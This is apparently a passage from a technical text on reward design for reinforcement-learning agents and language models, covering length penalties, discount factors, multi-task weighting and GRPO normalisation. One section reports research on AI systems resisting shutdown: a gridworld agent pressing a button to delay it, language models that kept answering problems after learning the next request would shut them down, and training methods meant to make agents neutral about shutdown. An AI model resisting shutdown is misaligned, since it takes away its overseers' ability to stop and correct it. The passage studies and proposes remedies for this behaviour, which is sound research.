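Quitting has the higher expected return, even though the agent could solve most of the tasks. Attempting a task is better only if the chance of success is above 70%. Idling was best in the earlier example, where the no-op had no penalty, but here it is penalized as much as working, so the agent does best by ending the episode.

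Besides cutting the charge, the designer could add a penalty for ending the episode without success. For the 60% task, any penalty above about 0.17 makes the attempt worthwhile. If the chance of success were 10%, as it might be early in training, the penalty would have to be above 6.

Penalizing length only when the agent succeeds is often simpler. Quitting then earns 0, and the 15-turn attempt earns 0.6 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.15 on average. As long as the total penalty stays below 1, an attempt with any chance of success earns more on average than quitting. The disadvantage is that the agent has no reason to stop early on an impossible task, since it earns 0 however long it takes to fail.

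*RetroAgent* (2026), which trains a language model to plan the synthesis of chemicals, uses a reward of this kind. A complete route to available ingredients earns 1, minus penalties for searching too much and for routes with too many steps. Each penalty is 0 up to a threshold of 20, then rises by 0.02 per unit to a maximum of 0.3, so the two together take away at most 0.6. Failure earns −1 however long it takes, and an agent that never makes a valid tool call gets −1.5, which makes quitting immediately the worst option.

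### Rewards that depend on staying switched on

An agent that can affect when its episode ends has a reason to delay the end if it expects more reward from continuing, and to hasten it if it expects more penalties. When γ was 1, one of Pardo and colleagues' Hopper agents that could not see the time left learned to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling. The agent in the quitting example ended its episode early.

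The same incentives apply when the episode ends because someone shuts the agent down. They apply even if the reward function has no term for shutdown, as long as the agent can get more reward or avoid further penalties by changing when shutdown happens.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the incentive to delay in a small grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent had four timesteps by default but could add four more by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown. The most valuable coin it could reach was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. Agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins learned to press the button almost every time.

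Whether training penalises an interruption depends partly on whether the software treats it as termination or truncation. If it is treated as termination, the agent loses all later reward, so training favours whatever avoids the interruption. If it is treated as truncation, the software bootstraps, which means the update counts the later reward as though the agent had carried on. Thornley and colleagues cite an experiment by Leike and others in which an agent trained with Rainbow, an algorithm based on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, which improves its policy directly, learned to resist. But they point out that removing the reward for resistance doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown after training.

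Language models have also avoided shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

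Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general resistance to shutdown. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three models by giving clearer instructions. The experiment does not show what in training produced the behaviour, though rewarding only finished tasks is one plausible cause.

### Training for neutrality about episode length

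As a remedy, Thornley and colleagues propose training the agent to have no preference about how long its episodes last. It should still prefer a good four-step episode to a bad one, but it should have no preference between four steps and eight. They define preference by behaviour. An agent that always chooses one option prefers it, and an agent that chooses at random between two options has no preference between them.

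Their reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), has the agent play the same grid many times in a row and pays less for lengths it has already chosen often. On the $i$th run, the reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is 0.9, and it has nothing to do with the λ in PPO. Dividing by $m$ makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one.

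Suppose the agent has chosen the long run each of the first four times. On the fifth, $(i-1)/k$ is 2, so another perfect long run earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻² = 1.23. Over a series of 64 perfect runs, an agent that always chooses the long run earns about 19 in total, and an agent that chooses at random earns about 67 on average. The agent can't see how many runs it has completed or which lengths it chose, so it can't plan to alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

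The measure of neutrality was the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, $-\sum_l P(l) \log_2 P(l)$, where $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent chooses length $l$. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

| | Ordinary reward | DReST |
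|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.9945 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to a split of about 97 to 3. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, because they learned about both length and coins from each run. The designer also doesn't need to know $m$ exactly. In a separate test that didn't divide by $m$, neutrality stayed above 0.5 (a split of about 89 to 11) even when one length offered up to ten times as much as the other.

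Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses episode lengths at random in training would not resist shutdown at random in use, because outside these grids it seldom chooses an exact length. It can only change the probabilities of different lengths, and resisting shutdown usually takes effort or resources. They compare an agent that resisted anyway to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. The argument assumes that a capable agent won't act in this self-defeating way, and that resisting shutdown always uses effort or resources the agent could have put into its task.

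Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the first, tested this prediction in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long run. Training reduced Qwen's probability of choosing the long run from 99.5% to 48.7%, and the trained model almost never chose the worse result for either length.

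The team then gave the models a different kind of question, in which they could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting lower scores. In one example, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but doing so lowers the scores to 3 and 8. Reducing the chance raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but makes the work worse whichever shutdown time occurs, so a neutral agent should decline.

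| Average probability of influencing shutdown | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 23% |

After training, influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on at most 1% of questions for both models, down from 59% for Qwen and 53% for Llama. This training included no questions about changing probabilities, so the result is some evidence that neutrality carries over. But Llama became less likely to influence shutdown even where doing so would have improved the work at both lengths, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the topic. The questions were also short and hypothetical, so the answers do not show how an agent would behave with hours of work under way and real means of delaying shutdown.

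Thorstad objects that neutrality gives up too much, because an agent can often do more good in a longer run and a neutral agent ignores this. In the original grid, an agent that always presses the button collects 3, while a neutral one averages 2.5. If the distant coin were worth 300, the neutral agent would still miss it half the time. Its usefulness score would be perfect anyway, because each run is scored only against others of the same length.

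Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They expect neutral agents to be useful when the length of a run is uncertain or outside their control, but they have not tested this yet.

The loss in performance depends on what the designer counts as an episode's length. The coding agent from earlier succeeds 50% of the time if it submits at once and 90% if it tests its work first. If length means the number of turns before submission, DReST would train the agent to skip the test half the time, which would lower its average success rate to 70%. The designer can avoid this by counting only the time until shutdown, so that the agent remains free to decide how long a task needs. The training environments would then have to include shutdown as an event separate from finishing the task and give the agent some way to influence it.

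## Setting the discount factor

A time limit removes all reward after a certain point. Before that point, a discount factor γ below 1 gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. A designer may lower γ because earlier success is worth more or because a lower γ makes training more stable. The best value for one purpose can differ from the best value for the other, and an agent trained with too low a γ may rush work that needs care.

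### The effective horizon

If an agent earned 1 at every timestep forever, its return would be

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

This sum is the effective horizon, the number of undiscounted rewards of 1 that would give the same return. With γ = 0.95, it is 20 timesteps. The effective horizon is a rule of thumb rather than a cutoff, since a reward 20 timesteps away still has a weight of 0.36, and rewards at least that far away make up 36% of the sum. The half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight, is $\ln 0.5 / \ln \gamma$, or roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon.

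| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 100 timesteps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Unlimited | None | 1 |

At the other extreme, setting γ = 0 trains the agent only for the reward that immediately follows each action. Some researchers have considered doing this as a safety measure.

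Discounting has the same effect on the expected return as ending the episode at random. If the episode has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending after each timestep, the nth reward arrives with probability $\gamma^{n-1}$, which is its weight in the discounted return. A designer can therefore choose γ to represent the risk that an episode ends early. For example, if there is a 1% chance after each turn that the user cancels the job, γ = 0.99 represents that risk. But if the training environment already simulates the cancellations, γ should be 1. Using 0.99 as well would count the risk twice, as if the chance were about 2%.

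A fixed chance of ending also keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time. Its choice between two rewards depends on their sizes and the number of turns between them, whether they are one turn away or fifty. This no longer holds if the risk is unknown. Suppose half of all jobs have a 1% chance of ending after each turn and the other half have a 20% chance. The average weight is 0.895 for a reward one turn away and 0.41 for a reward 20 turns away. A single γ of 0.895 would give the later reward a weight of only 0.11. The average falls more slowly because a job that has lasted 20 turns is probably one of the safer ones. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) notes that a mixture of ordinary discount curves can represent hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

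The effect of γ also depends on what counts as a timestep. A γ of 0.999 per token looks close to 1, but over a turn of 2,000 tokens it becomes

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135.$$

A discount factor of 0.999 per token gives an effective horizon of 1,000 tokens, which is half of a 2,000-token turn. Discounting per token also discourages long reasoning. Discounting per turn doesn't, but it encourages the agent to combine several commands into one.

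### A quick plan or a careful one

Suppose the coupon agent can choose between two plans. The quick plan is to edit the most suspicious line and submit on turn 5, with a 60% chance of success. The careful plan is to read the surrounding code, run the tests and submit on turn 15, with a 90% chance. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected returns are $0.6\,\gamma^4$ and $0.9\,\gamma^{14}$.

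| γ per turn | Effective horizon | Quick plan | Careful plan | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 turns | 0.39 | 0.21 | Quick |
| 0.95 | 20 turns | 0.49 | 0.44 | Quick |
| 0.96 | 25 turns | 0.51 | 0.51 | About equal |
| 0.99 | 100 turns | 0.58 | 0.78 | Careful |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.90 | Careful |

The plans are equally good when $\gamma^{10} = 0.6/0.9$, which gives γ ≈ 0.960. At 0.95, the careful plan is worse, even though it fits well within the effective horizon of 20 turns, because its extra chance of success doesn't make up for ten more turns of discounting. If the careful plan took until turn 55, γ would have to be above 0.992 for it to be better, so the right value is hard to choose when one agent has to handle tasks of very different lengths.

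Whether 0.95 is a mistake depends on how likely the user is to give up. If the user has a 5% chance of giving up after each turn, the quick plan delivers a working repair 49% of the time and the careful plan 44%, so the quick plan is correct. If the user is willing to wait, an agent trained with γ = 0.95 succeeds on 60% of tasks when it could have succeeded on 90%.

Raising γ doesn't always favour the option with later rewards. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, an agent can take a reward of 10 at once, or take a path that pays 0, then 50, then −50. The path is worth

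$$50\gamma - 50\gamma^2,$$

which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.5 gives up 10 for a path whose rewards add up to zero, because the discounting reduces the loss more than the gain just before it. With γ = 0.2 the agent avoids the path because the gain is too far away, and with γ = 0.9 it avoids the path because the loss counts almost as much as the gain. A coding agent faces the same kind of choice if a shortcut passes one test now and causes another to fail a few turns later.

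### Why γ = 1 is the usual choice

In a task that never ends, the undiscounted return can be infinite. An agent that earns 2 per timestep is doing better than one that earns 1, but both totals are infinite and can't be compared. A γ below 1 keeps the return finite. In an episode of at most $T$ timesteps, the return can't exceed $T$ times the largest reward, so it stays finite even with γ = 1.

Yang and colleagues give this as the reason γ = 1, the usual value for language models, is mathematically sound. It also has practical advantages. Many users care whether a repair works, not how many turns it took. With γ = 1, the designer doesn't have to worry about whether a turn is 200 tokens long or 2,000. But nothing in the return discourages waste, so developers control length with cutoffs and penalties like those in the previous section. Yang and colleagues describe a γ slightly below 1 as a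 simple alternative that researchers have barely explored, and suggest studying how it would interact with length penalties.

When the agent's only reward comes at the end and is discounted, an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected return than quitting, because a failed attempt earns 0 however long it takes. A penalty for every turn can make quitting the better choice. For example, with a penalty of 0.05 per turn, quitting is better than a 15-turn attempt with a 60% chance of success. With γ = 0.95 and no penalty, the same attempt has an expected return of about 0.29.

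### Accuracy first, then length

If two plans are equally likely to succeed, any γ between 0 and 1 favours the one that tends to succeed sooner. It may also favour a worse plan because it is shorter. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) shows that, in a certain sense, this risk disappears when γ is close enough to 1.

They consider tasks with one reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, at the end of an episode of at most $H$ timesteps. Let $p$ be a policy's chance of success, $L$ the average length of its successful episodes, and ε = 1 − γ. For small ε, the weight $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$ is approximately $1 - (n-1)\varepsilon$. Averaging over episodes gives

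$$J_\gamma = p\,\big[1 - \varepsilon\,(L-1)\big] + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $J_\gamma$ is the expected discounted return and $R$ is the error of the approximation. As γ approaches 1, the terms with ε shrink towards zero, and any difference in $p$ eventually outweighs them. If two policies have the same $p$, the one with the smaller $L$ has the higher return.

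For the careful plan, the approximation at γ = 0.99 is 0.9 × (1 − 0.01 × 14) = 0.774, close to the true value of 0.782. At γ = 0.95, it gives 0.27, but the true value is 0.44. The formula is useful only when ε times the length of the episode is small.

Ayoub and colleagues connect this to an idea David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. They prove that in these tasks every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful episodes on average. A designer could then remove wasted steps without reducing accuracy, up to a point that depends on the task and the model.

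They also prove that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many policies to choose from. The difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ, such as

$$0.9\,\gamma^{14} - 0.6\,\gamma^4$$

for the careful and quick plans. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots. Once γ is above the largest root below 1 for any pair of policies, no pair can change order again. With only these two plans, the threshold is 0.960.

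The threshold can be much higher when the longer plan is only slightly more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent has a third plan, which takes 20 turns and succeeds 91% of the time. It earns a higher discounted reward than the 15-turn plan only if $\gamma^5$ is above 0.9/0.91, which puts the threshold for γ at about 0.998. At γ = 0.99, the agent would give up one percentage point of success to save five turns. Many designers would accept that trade, but the theorem covers only values of γ that rule it out.

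The theorem is also hard to apply to a real network. A model that samples its tokens has infinitely many possible policies, and there may be no threshold below 1 that works for all of them. Ayoub and colleagues therefore consider the policy that always chooses the most probable token after training. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many such policies, and they give an upper bound on the threshold. This bound is too close to 1 to be useful. For a deterministic task with only ten states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it guarantees the result only if γ is within about $10^{-154}$ of 1. The theorem also describes the best policy available, which training may not find.

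### Shorter reasoning in practice

In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial. They searched for the lowest value that kept training accuracy at the undiscounted level, and gave each response the reward

$$R = \gamma^{K}\, r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. The discount applied neither to the reward for correct formatting nor to the tokens of the final answer. When the team discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the answer checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

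The team trained the model with GRPO. Treating a whole response as one action normally removes the effect of γ, but here the software applies the discount before passing the reward to GRPO. The team also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too fast can stop reasoning. Since shorter answers provide less training data, they adjusted the number of attempts where necessary to keep the total number of tokens comparable.

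| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 → γ < 1 | Average tokens, γ = 1 → γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 |
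| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% → 10.7% | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% → 27.4% | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OlympiadBench | 35.1% → 34.8% | 798 → 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. The GSM8K and MATH figures are the most reliable because they average three training runs per model. The large gains on AMC and AIME should carry less weight because these exams are small. For example, Phi-4's gain on AIME is fewer than two problems out of 30.

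The experimental results are consistent with the theory, but they aren't a very strict test of it. The team considered only discounted runs that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy, then reported the one with the shortest answers. This selection explains some of the agreement in accuracy, although the test problems provide a separate check. The paper doesn't state the values of γ used for these results. In a further experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lower values of γ made responses shorter but could reduce accuracy, as in the choice between the quick and careful plans.

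GRPO may also make the exact value of γ less important than the theory suggests. Suppose four attempts at an easy problem are all correct and use 200, 250, 300 and 350 reasoning tokens. Their rewards range from 0.980 to 0.966 with γ = 0.9999, and from 0.819 to 0.705 with γ = 0.999. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation and there is no other reward, the scores are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.5 and −1.3 in both cases. Even a tiny discount therefore produces strong pressure to be brief on problems that the agent always solves. The size of γ matters more when some attempts fail.

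These were all mathematics problems that the model answered in a single response. The GEM experiments give some evidence for tasks with many turns. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a game of guessing a number from 1 to 50, using several values of γ. With lower values, the agent took fewer turns and moved towards binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

A discount factor (γ) below 1 favours methods that win in fewer steps. To find a number from 1 to 50, binary search needs at most 6 guesses and averages 4.9, while guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on averages 25.5. If a win earns 1 and the agent has 50 guesses, both methods always win, so both have a return of 1 when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.67 for binary search and 0.20 for counting upwards. Lowering γ doesn't reduce accuracy here because the fastest method also always wins. In software repair,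 the quickest route is often less reliable, so we can't assume the same result there.

### When episodes outgrow the horizon

A γ that is too low can also stop an agent from learning what its later decisions are worth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that controls a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions. The problem, OneMax, is to find a hidden string of $n$ bits given only the number of bits that match. At each step the agent chooses how many candidates to try.

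With the common default of γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. A good policy derived from theory needs about 67 steps when $n$ = 50 and about 150 when $n$ = 100. In the longer episodes, rewards from step 70 onwards have less than half their full weight. Most of the steps come late in the search, where choosing the right number of candidates matters most. The agent matched the theoretical policy when $n$ = 50 but was 8% worse when $n$ = 100.

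Larger problems are harder for other reasons too, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of γ. The team also varied γ with the other settings fixed. They tested PPO and DDQN, which learns the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. The table shows how many candidates per bit the best policies they found with the basic reward tested, where lower is better.

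| Bits | Theoretical policy | DDQN, γ = 0.99 | DDQN, γ = 1 | PPO, γ = 0.99 | PPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.48 | 5.43 | 4.93 | 5.53 | 5.55 |
| 100 | 5.93 | 6.44 | 5.50 | 6.67 | 6.64 |
| 200 | 6.24 | 7.05 | 5.86 | 7.81 | 7.65 |
| 300 | 6.30 | 8.62 | 6.03 | 8.53 | 8.49 |

Removing the discount let DDQN beat the theoretical policy at every size, which is good evidence that the short horizon had limited its performance. PPO hardly changed. With rescaled rewards it gained more from a high γ on the smaller problems, but it beat the theoretical policy only at 50 bits. Nguyen and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulties to noise. The variance of the return stayed around 20 with γ = 0.99 but rose steeply with episode length when γ was 1. Most language-model agents learn with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, so DDQN's large gain may not apply to them.

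The best γ also depended on the reward. When the team subtracted a constant from the reward at every step to encourage exploration, DDQN learned fastest and found its best policies with γ = 0.99. Over a long episode, subtracting $b$ per step changes the estimated values by about $b/(1-\gamma)$, which becomes very large as γ approaches 1.

### Part of the goal or an aid to learning

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the discount factor γ should ideally come from the task, since it expresses the task's purpose. In practice, researchers training neural networks often lower γ to make learning more stable, even when the task involves no discounting.

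Lower values help partly because they reduce noise. If the rewards are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a long discounted sum is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the variance of the return is about 50$\sigma^2$, compared with 1,000$\sigma^2$ for an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps. A lower γ also limits errors in a critic. In an earlier example, an agent ran pointless commands until the time limit while its critic valued every state in the loop at 0.9. Bootstrapping never corrected that estimate with γ = 1, but with γ = 0.95 each round of updates multiplies it by 0.95, so it falls to 0.32 after 20 rounds.

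Lowering γ also changes the goal the agent trains for. A designer who uses γ = 0.95 only for stability will still get an agent that prefers the quick plan. For reducing noise, lowering λ in PPO is a better first choice, because with an accurate critic it doesn't change which policy is best. *CompactionRL* takes this approach, with γ = 1 and λ below 1. It isn't always enough, however, because Nguyen and colleagues found that lowering λ did not fix PPO's failure on OneMax.

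Whatever the reason for discounting, designers should judge a value of γ by how well the trained agent achieves the intended goal. Samiei and colleagues did this in small grid worlds by training with ten values of γ and comparing the total reward per episode. In one task, the agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 scattered items. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the items were in tight clusters and about 32 when they were spread out. Fewer items also favoured a longer horizon. In another task, the agent had to reach a distant goal while avoiding lava. Horizons from 8 to 512 steps worked well, but γ = 1 did not, even though success was measured without discounting.

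The right horizon probably depends less on the length of the episode than on the delay between a decision and its consequences. This would explain why a horizon shorter than the episode worked here but did harm in OneMax. An agent can gather scattered items well by repeatedly heading for the nearest ones, so a horizon of 32 steps is enough even in an episode of thousands. A coding agent rewarded only at the end has no earlier rewards to guide it, and its early decisions may affect the result 60 turns later.

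### Updates that follow no objective

Most policy-gradient software doesn't maximise the discounted return from the start of the episode, because it omits the factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$ in the basic learning rule. With the factor included, the agent would learn almost nothing about late turns, which is the practical reason for omitting it. For example, with γ = 0.95, the factor is 0.006 on turn 100. Without the factor, the software treats every turn as if it were the start of the episode.

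Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update is not the gradient of any function. For example, suppose an agent continues past turn 1 with probability $x$ and then succeeds on turn 2 with probability $y$, for a reward of 1. The discounted objective is $\gamma x y$, so its gradient with respect to $(x, y)$ is $(\gamma y, \gamma x)$, but the common update is $(\gamma y, x)$. In a true gradient, the derivative of the first component with respect to $y$ equals the derivative of the second with respect to $x$. Here those derivatives are $\gamma$ and 1, so they are equal only if $\gamma = 1$.

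An update that doesn't optimize any objective may not lead to a good policy. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B on two successive turns that look the same to it, and γ is 0.5.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 at once |
| B | 1 at once | 5, one turn later |

On turn 1, B is better by 1. On turn 2, A is better by 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, with discounting started from that turn. The common update gives the two turns equal weight and favours A by 0.5, so training moves towards always choosing A. But that policy has a discounted return of 2, compared with 2.25 for always choosing B. Without discounting, the totals are 4 for A and 6 for B. Training therefore ends at the worst policy by both measures. Nota and Thomas construct a case with the same outcome.

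The problem arises here because the agent has to use the same probabilities on both turns. If it could tell the turns apart, either update would lead it to choose B and then A, which is the best discounted policy. A language-model agent can usually tell its turns apart, but it uses the same weights for all of them, so a change that improves its choices on one turn may worsen them on another. It is unclear how often this causes trouble. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training usually fails, and PPO has worked well on many tasks even though it normally omits the factor.

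With γ = 1 there is no mismatch. There is also none in the reward that Ayoub and colleagues use, apart from the changes that GRPO itself makes to the update. When the only reward is $r_T$ at the end, the correct weight for every action is

$$\gamma^{t-1} \times \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T = \gamma^{T-1} r_T,$$

which is the same on every turn. Multiplying the final reward by a power of γ and applying the result to the whole response therefore gives the right weight without a separate factor for each turn. The number-guessing experiments do have the mismatch whenever γ is below 1.

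### The case against discounting

A more basic objection concerns continuing tasks, which have no episodes. Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that discounting doesn't define a proper goal for such tasks when the agent uses a neural network or any other approximation.

If an agent could choose its action separately in every state, some policy would have the highest discounted value in all of them. A network of limited size may be unable to represent that policy. Of the policies it can represent, one may be worth 5 in state X and 3 in state Y, while another may be worth 4 in both. Neither is better in both states, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each state.

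In a continuing task, a natural choice is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Let $\bar V$ be the average discounted value with these weights and $\bar r$ the average reward per timestep. The next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so

$$\bar V = \bar r + \gamma \bar V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \bar V = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the policies rank. Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward directly.

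The objection mostly doesn't apply to finite episodes. Each episode begins from a known set of starting situations, so the expected return from the start gives every policy a single score, whether or not the network can represent the ideal policy. Changing γ can also change how policies rank, as it does for the quick and careful plans. But a similar difficulty returns when episodes are much longer than the effective horizon. With γ = 0.95 and a reward on every turn of a 1,000-turn episode, the first 100 turns carry 99.4% of the weight, so the agent's performance over the other 900 barely affects the score.

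Where the episode ends also affects which plan is better. At γ = 0.99, the careful plan is better for a single task, by 0.78 to 0.58. Now suppose the coding agent receives a new task as soon as it submits the last one, and the tasks never run out. Always using the quick plan is then worth 11.8 and always using the careful plan 5.6, because finishing early brings forward the reward from every later task. The quick plan also has the higher average reward, with 0.12 successes per turn against 0.06. It is the right choice if more tasks are always waiting and a failed repair only wastes time. For a user with a single repair to make, the careful plan is still better.

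## Training one agent on many tasks

Cotra's Alex learns all its tasks with a single set of weights. To train such an agent, the software draws a task at the start of each episode, and the agent trains for its average return over all the tasks. If $w_i$ is the probability of drawing task $i$ and $J_i$ is the expected return on that task, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,J_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

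This formula has the agent train for the tasks in the mixture, in proportions the designer may not have intended, and includes no term for general ability.

### How much each task counts

Suppose task $i$ gives a single reward $c_i$ for success, success comes at turn $L_i$, and the agent succeeds with probability $p_i$. Then

$$J_i = c_i\,\gamma^{L_i-1}\,p_i,$$

and each extra percentage point of success on the task raises the objective in proportion to $w_i\,c_i\,\gamma^{L_i-1}$. The sampling rate, the size of the reward and the length of the episode therefore all affect what the agent trains for.

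Episode length can outweigh both reward size and how often each task is sampled. Suppose γ is 0.99 per turn, and two tasks each have a reward of 1 and are sampled equally often. At the start of the episode, the discounted reward for success at turn 5 is 0.99⁴, or 0.961, while for success at turn 500 it is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.0066. The short task therefore counts about 145 times as much. Raising the success rate on the long task from 0% to 100% would increase the objective only about as much as raising the success rate on the short task by 0.7 percentage points.

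This matters when a behavior helps on one task but hurts on another. Suppose testing before submission raises the agent's success rate on the long task from 20% to 60% but lowers it on the short task, which has a tight turn limit, from 90% to 85%. The gain is eight times the loss with γ = 1, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted loss is 18 times the discounted gain, so training discourages testing. With enough capacity and training, the agent could learn to test only on long tasks, and the weighting of the tasks would not matter. It matters in practice because the tasks share the network's parameters and training is finite.

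The designer could draw the long task 145 times as often, but the agent would then spend 72,500 turns on it for every 5 turns on the short one. Raising the reward for the long task to 145 needs no extra computation, but each rare success then causes a very large update. Setting γ to 1 removes the imbalance caused by length but not the imbalance caused by reward scale. A game with scores up to 1,000 would still count 1,000 times as much as a test with a reward of 1.

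The ratio of 145 applies to the objective. The usual update omits the factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$, which raises the weight of a successful action on turn 499 of the long task to 0.99 but leaves the weight on turn 1 at 0.0066. The agent therefore gets much more training in how to finish long tasks than in how to begin them.

### Normalising returns

Dividing each task's returns by their standard deviation removes differences in scale. GRPO does this for every group of attempts. If the same share of attempts succeeds on two tasks, and all successes on a given task take the same number of turns, a success gets the same score on both tasks, whatever the reward or the discount.

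Normalising over a whole batch does not have this effect if the batch mixes tasks. Suppose half the episodes come from a game that returns 0 or 1,000 and half from a puzzle that returns 0 or 1, and the agent succeeds half the time at each. The standard deviation of the batch is about 433, so after normalisation a win in the game scores 2.3 more than a loss, while solving the puzzle scores 0.002 more than failing. Liu and colleagues' return batch normalisation would have this problem unless the software applied it to each task separately.

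GRPO's division also changes the objective. With large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation for task $i$ is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, so the average update becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_i}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}} = \nabla_\theta \sum_i w_i \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i}.$$

The agent is no longer trained to maximize its average success rate across tasks. A gain of one percentage point counts five times as much on a task with a 1% success rate as on a task with a 50% success rate. With groups of ten episodes, it counts only about 1.6 times as much, because most groups from the 1% task contain no successes and so don't change the agent.

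Normalisation doesn't change how often each task is sampled, and tasks the agent always or never solves still give no signal. A group of ten attempts at the same task contains both successes and failures 99.8% of the time if the agent's success rate is 50%, 65% of the time if it is 10% or 90%, and only 10% of the time if it is 1% or 99%.

### Tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

One remedy, which *DAPO* introduced for GRPO, is to discard groups in which every attempt has the same reward and draw more tasks until the batch is full. This keeps the batches useful but wastes computation. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 100 attempts to get one usable group of ten.

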